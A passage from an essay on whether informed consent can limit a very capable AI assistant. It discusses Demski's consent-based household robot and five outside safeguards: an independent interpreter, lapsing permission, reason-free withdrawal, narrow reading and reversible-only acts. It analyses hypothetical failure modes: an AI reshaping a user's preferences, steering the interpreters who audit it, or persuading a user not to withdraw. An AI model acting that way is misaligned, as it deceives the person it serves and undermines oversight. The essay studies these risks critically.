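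Even a system that reliably benefited people could wrong them by acting without their consent, just as the surgeon who operated on the woman's left ear could have wronged her even if the operation succeeded. Healey criticises the common idea that consent is a "gate opener", valuable because it gives people control over what others may do, and argues that consent also makes a valuable kind of relationship possible. On that view, an assistant that always acted well but never asked Ana's permission would still be treating her as a child.

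Another reply is that a superintelligence should model the weaker person accurately, imagine that model with power equal to its own, and negotiate with it. This is a form of predicted consent. The system produces both sides of the negotiation, so the real person cannot object if the model misrepresents her.

### Making consent the system's own aim

Most proposals for a helpful AI have it learn what people value and then work to bring that about. In a 2019 essay, "Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?", the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asks what would happen if an AI instead acted only with people's informed consent. He roughly defines informed consent to a plan as wanting the AI to carry it out and understanding the consequences.

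He imagines a household robot that sits still until it is confident its owner has read the instruction booklet. It won't even ask what a command means unless the owner has agreed to such discussions. It also won't pry into the owner's private life to learn how to be more useful, because someone who agreed to discuss chores hasn't agreed to that.

Demski thinks a strict requirement of explicit consent would force people to approve every movement a robot makes. He would instead let the robot infer consent and require more confidence for more important acts. If it knows that its owner takes cream in coffee, for example, it can add the cream without asking.

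This proposal gives a system less reason to steer people. An AI that tries to maximise Ana's satisfaction might find it easiest to change what satisfies her, whereas one that needs her to understand its plan would have to explain that change and get her agreement. But Demski accepts that the robot must still work out what people believe and want, which is most of the original difficulty. He also finds it hard to decide which consequences people need to understand. A robot's trip to buy bananas will slightly alter the weather and might eventually change which city a hurricane hits. People don't need to consent to that side effect, but they would need to consent if the robot chose its route to cause the hurricane.

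Absolute respect for autonomy creates other difficulties too. A robot might be unable to change a baby's nappy, and a plan that affected everyone would seem to need everyone's consent.

A smaller version of Kumar's problem also remains, because the robot itself judges whether its owner understands. Byrnes worries that if a system has other goals, they will gradually distort a softer commitment to respecting people, while the system still describes what it does as helpful counsel. Demski's proposal seems worth building into a system, but it can't be the only safeguard, because a person who relies on it has to trust the robot's estimate of what she understands.

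### Supports that the system doesn't control

The remaining position is that consent can still limit a very capable system if other people and institutions back up the consent. There are at least five possible kinds of support, and a capable system could weaken each of them.

An independent interpreter would decide what Ana's permission covers, so the assistant would not judge its own mandate. The interpreter could reject a bundle, or a chain of precedents that ended with the assistant running her diary. But if the interpreter relied on the assistant's explanations, the assistant could steer the interpreter as easily as it could steer Ana. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the same danger for people who audit AI systems. The interpreter would need to start from Ana's original words and get records directly from shops and clinics. A human interpreter might not understand a very capable system's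 plan, and an AI interpreter might share the assistant's faults, especially if the same company had trained both. If nobody outside the system could understand a plan, the interpreter would have to refuse it, and Ana would sometimes miss a treatment that would have helped her.

If Ana's permission lapsed unless she renewed it, the effect of the AI's persuasion would have time to fade before she decided again. About 85% of the AI's effect on attitudes had gone when the researchers contacted people again, so after several months Ana might decide much as she would have without the original conversation. This would fail if the assistant itself asked her to renew, because it could persuade her again. Someone else should ask, preferably in a few words and with time for her to think. The experiment that slowed the AI down supports short, slow requests, though even the slowed AI moved people by nearly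 ten points. Renewal also does little for someone who has become dependent, since she will renew even if she dislikes the arrangement.

Ana should also be able to withdraw without giving reasons. If she has to explain herself, she has to argue with a system that may be better at arguing than any human. An assistant that answered "stop" with a persuasive reply could talk her out of it, perhaps by accurately describing what she would lose. Letting her withdraw without explanation means she will sometimes stop a useful service by mistake, but she can start it again. Checks at the commit point can make her withdrawal effective, but they can't help if the assistant has already influenced her so that she never wants to withdraw.

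The fourth support is to read doubtful terms narrowly. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and an assistant that benefits from a vague permission is in a similar position. "Keep me healthy" would then cover groceries and routine appointments but not friendships. The assistant could avoid this rule by treating every term as clear, so someone else has to decide which terms are doubtful. It could also persuade Ana to agree to broader wording without breaking the rule. A narrow reading can also exclude necessary actions. An assistant that noticed signs of a stroke should call an ambulance even if Ana had never mentioned emergencies.

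Finally, the standing permission could cover only reversible acts, with a separate request for anything else. This limits the damage when the other supports fail, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting manipulation. It would also exclude some ordinary help, such as emailing a doctor. A harder problem is that reversible acts can add up to something irreversible. Ana could make up for any single declined invitation with a phone call, but after a year of them she may have lost the friend. Someone would have to judge whether the whole series can be reversed, as well as each act, and the assistant shouldn't be the one keeping track.
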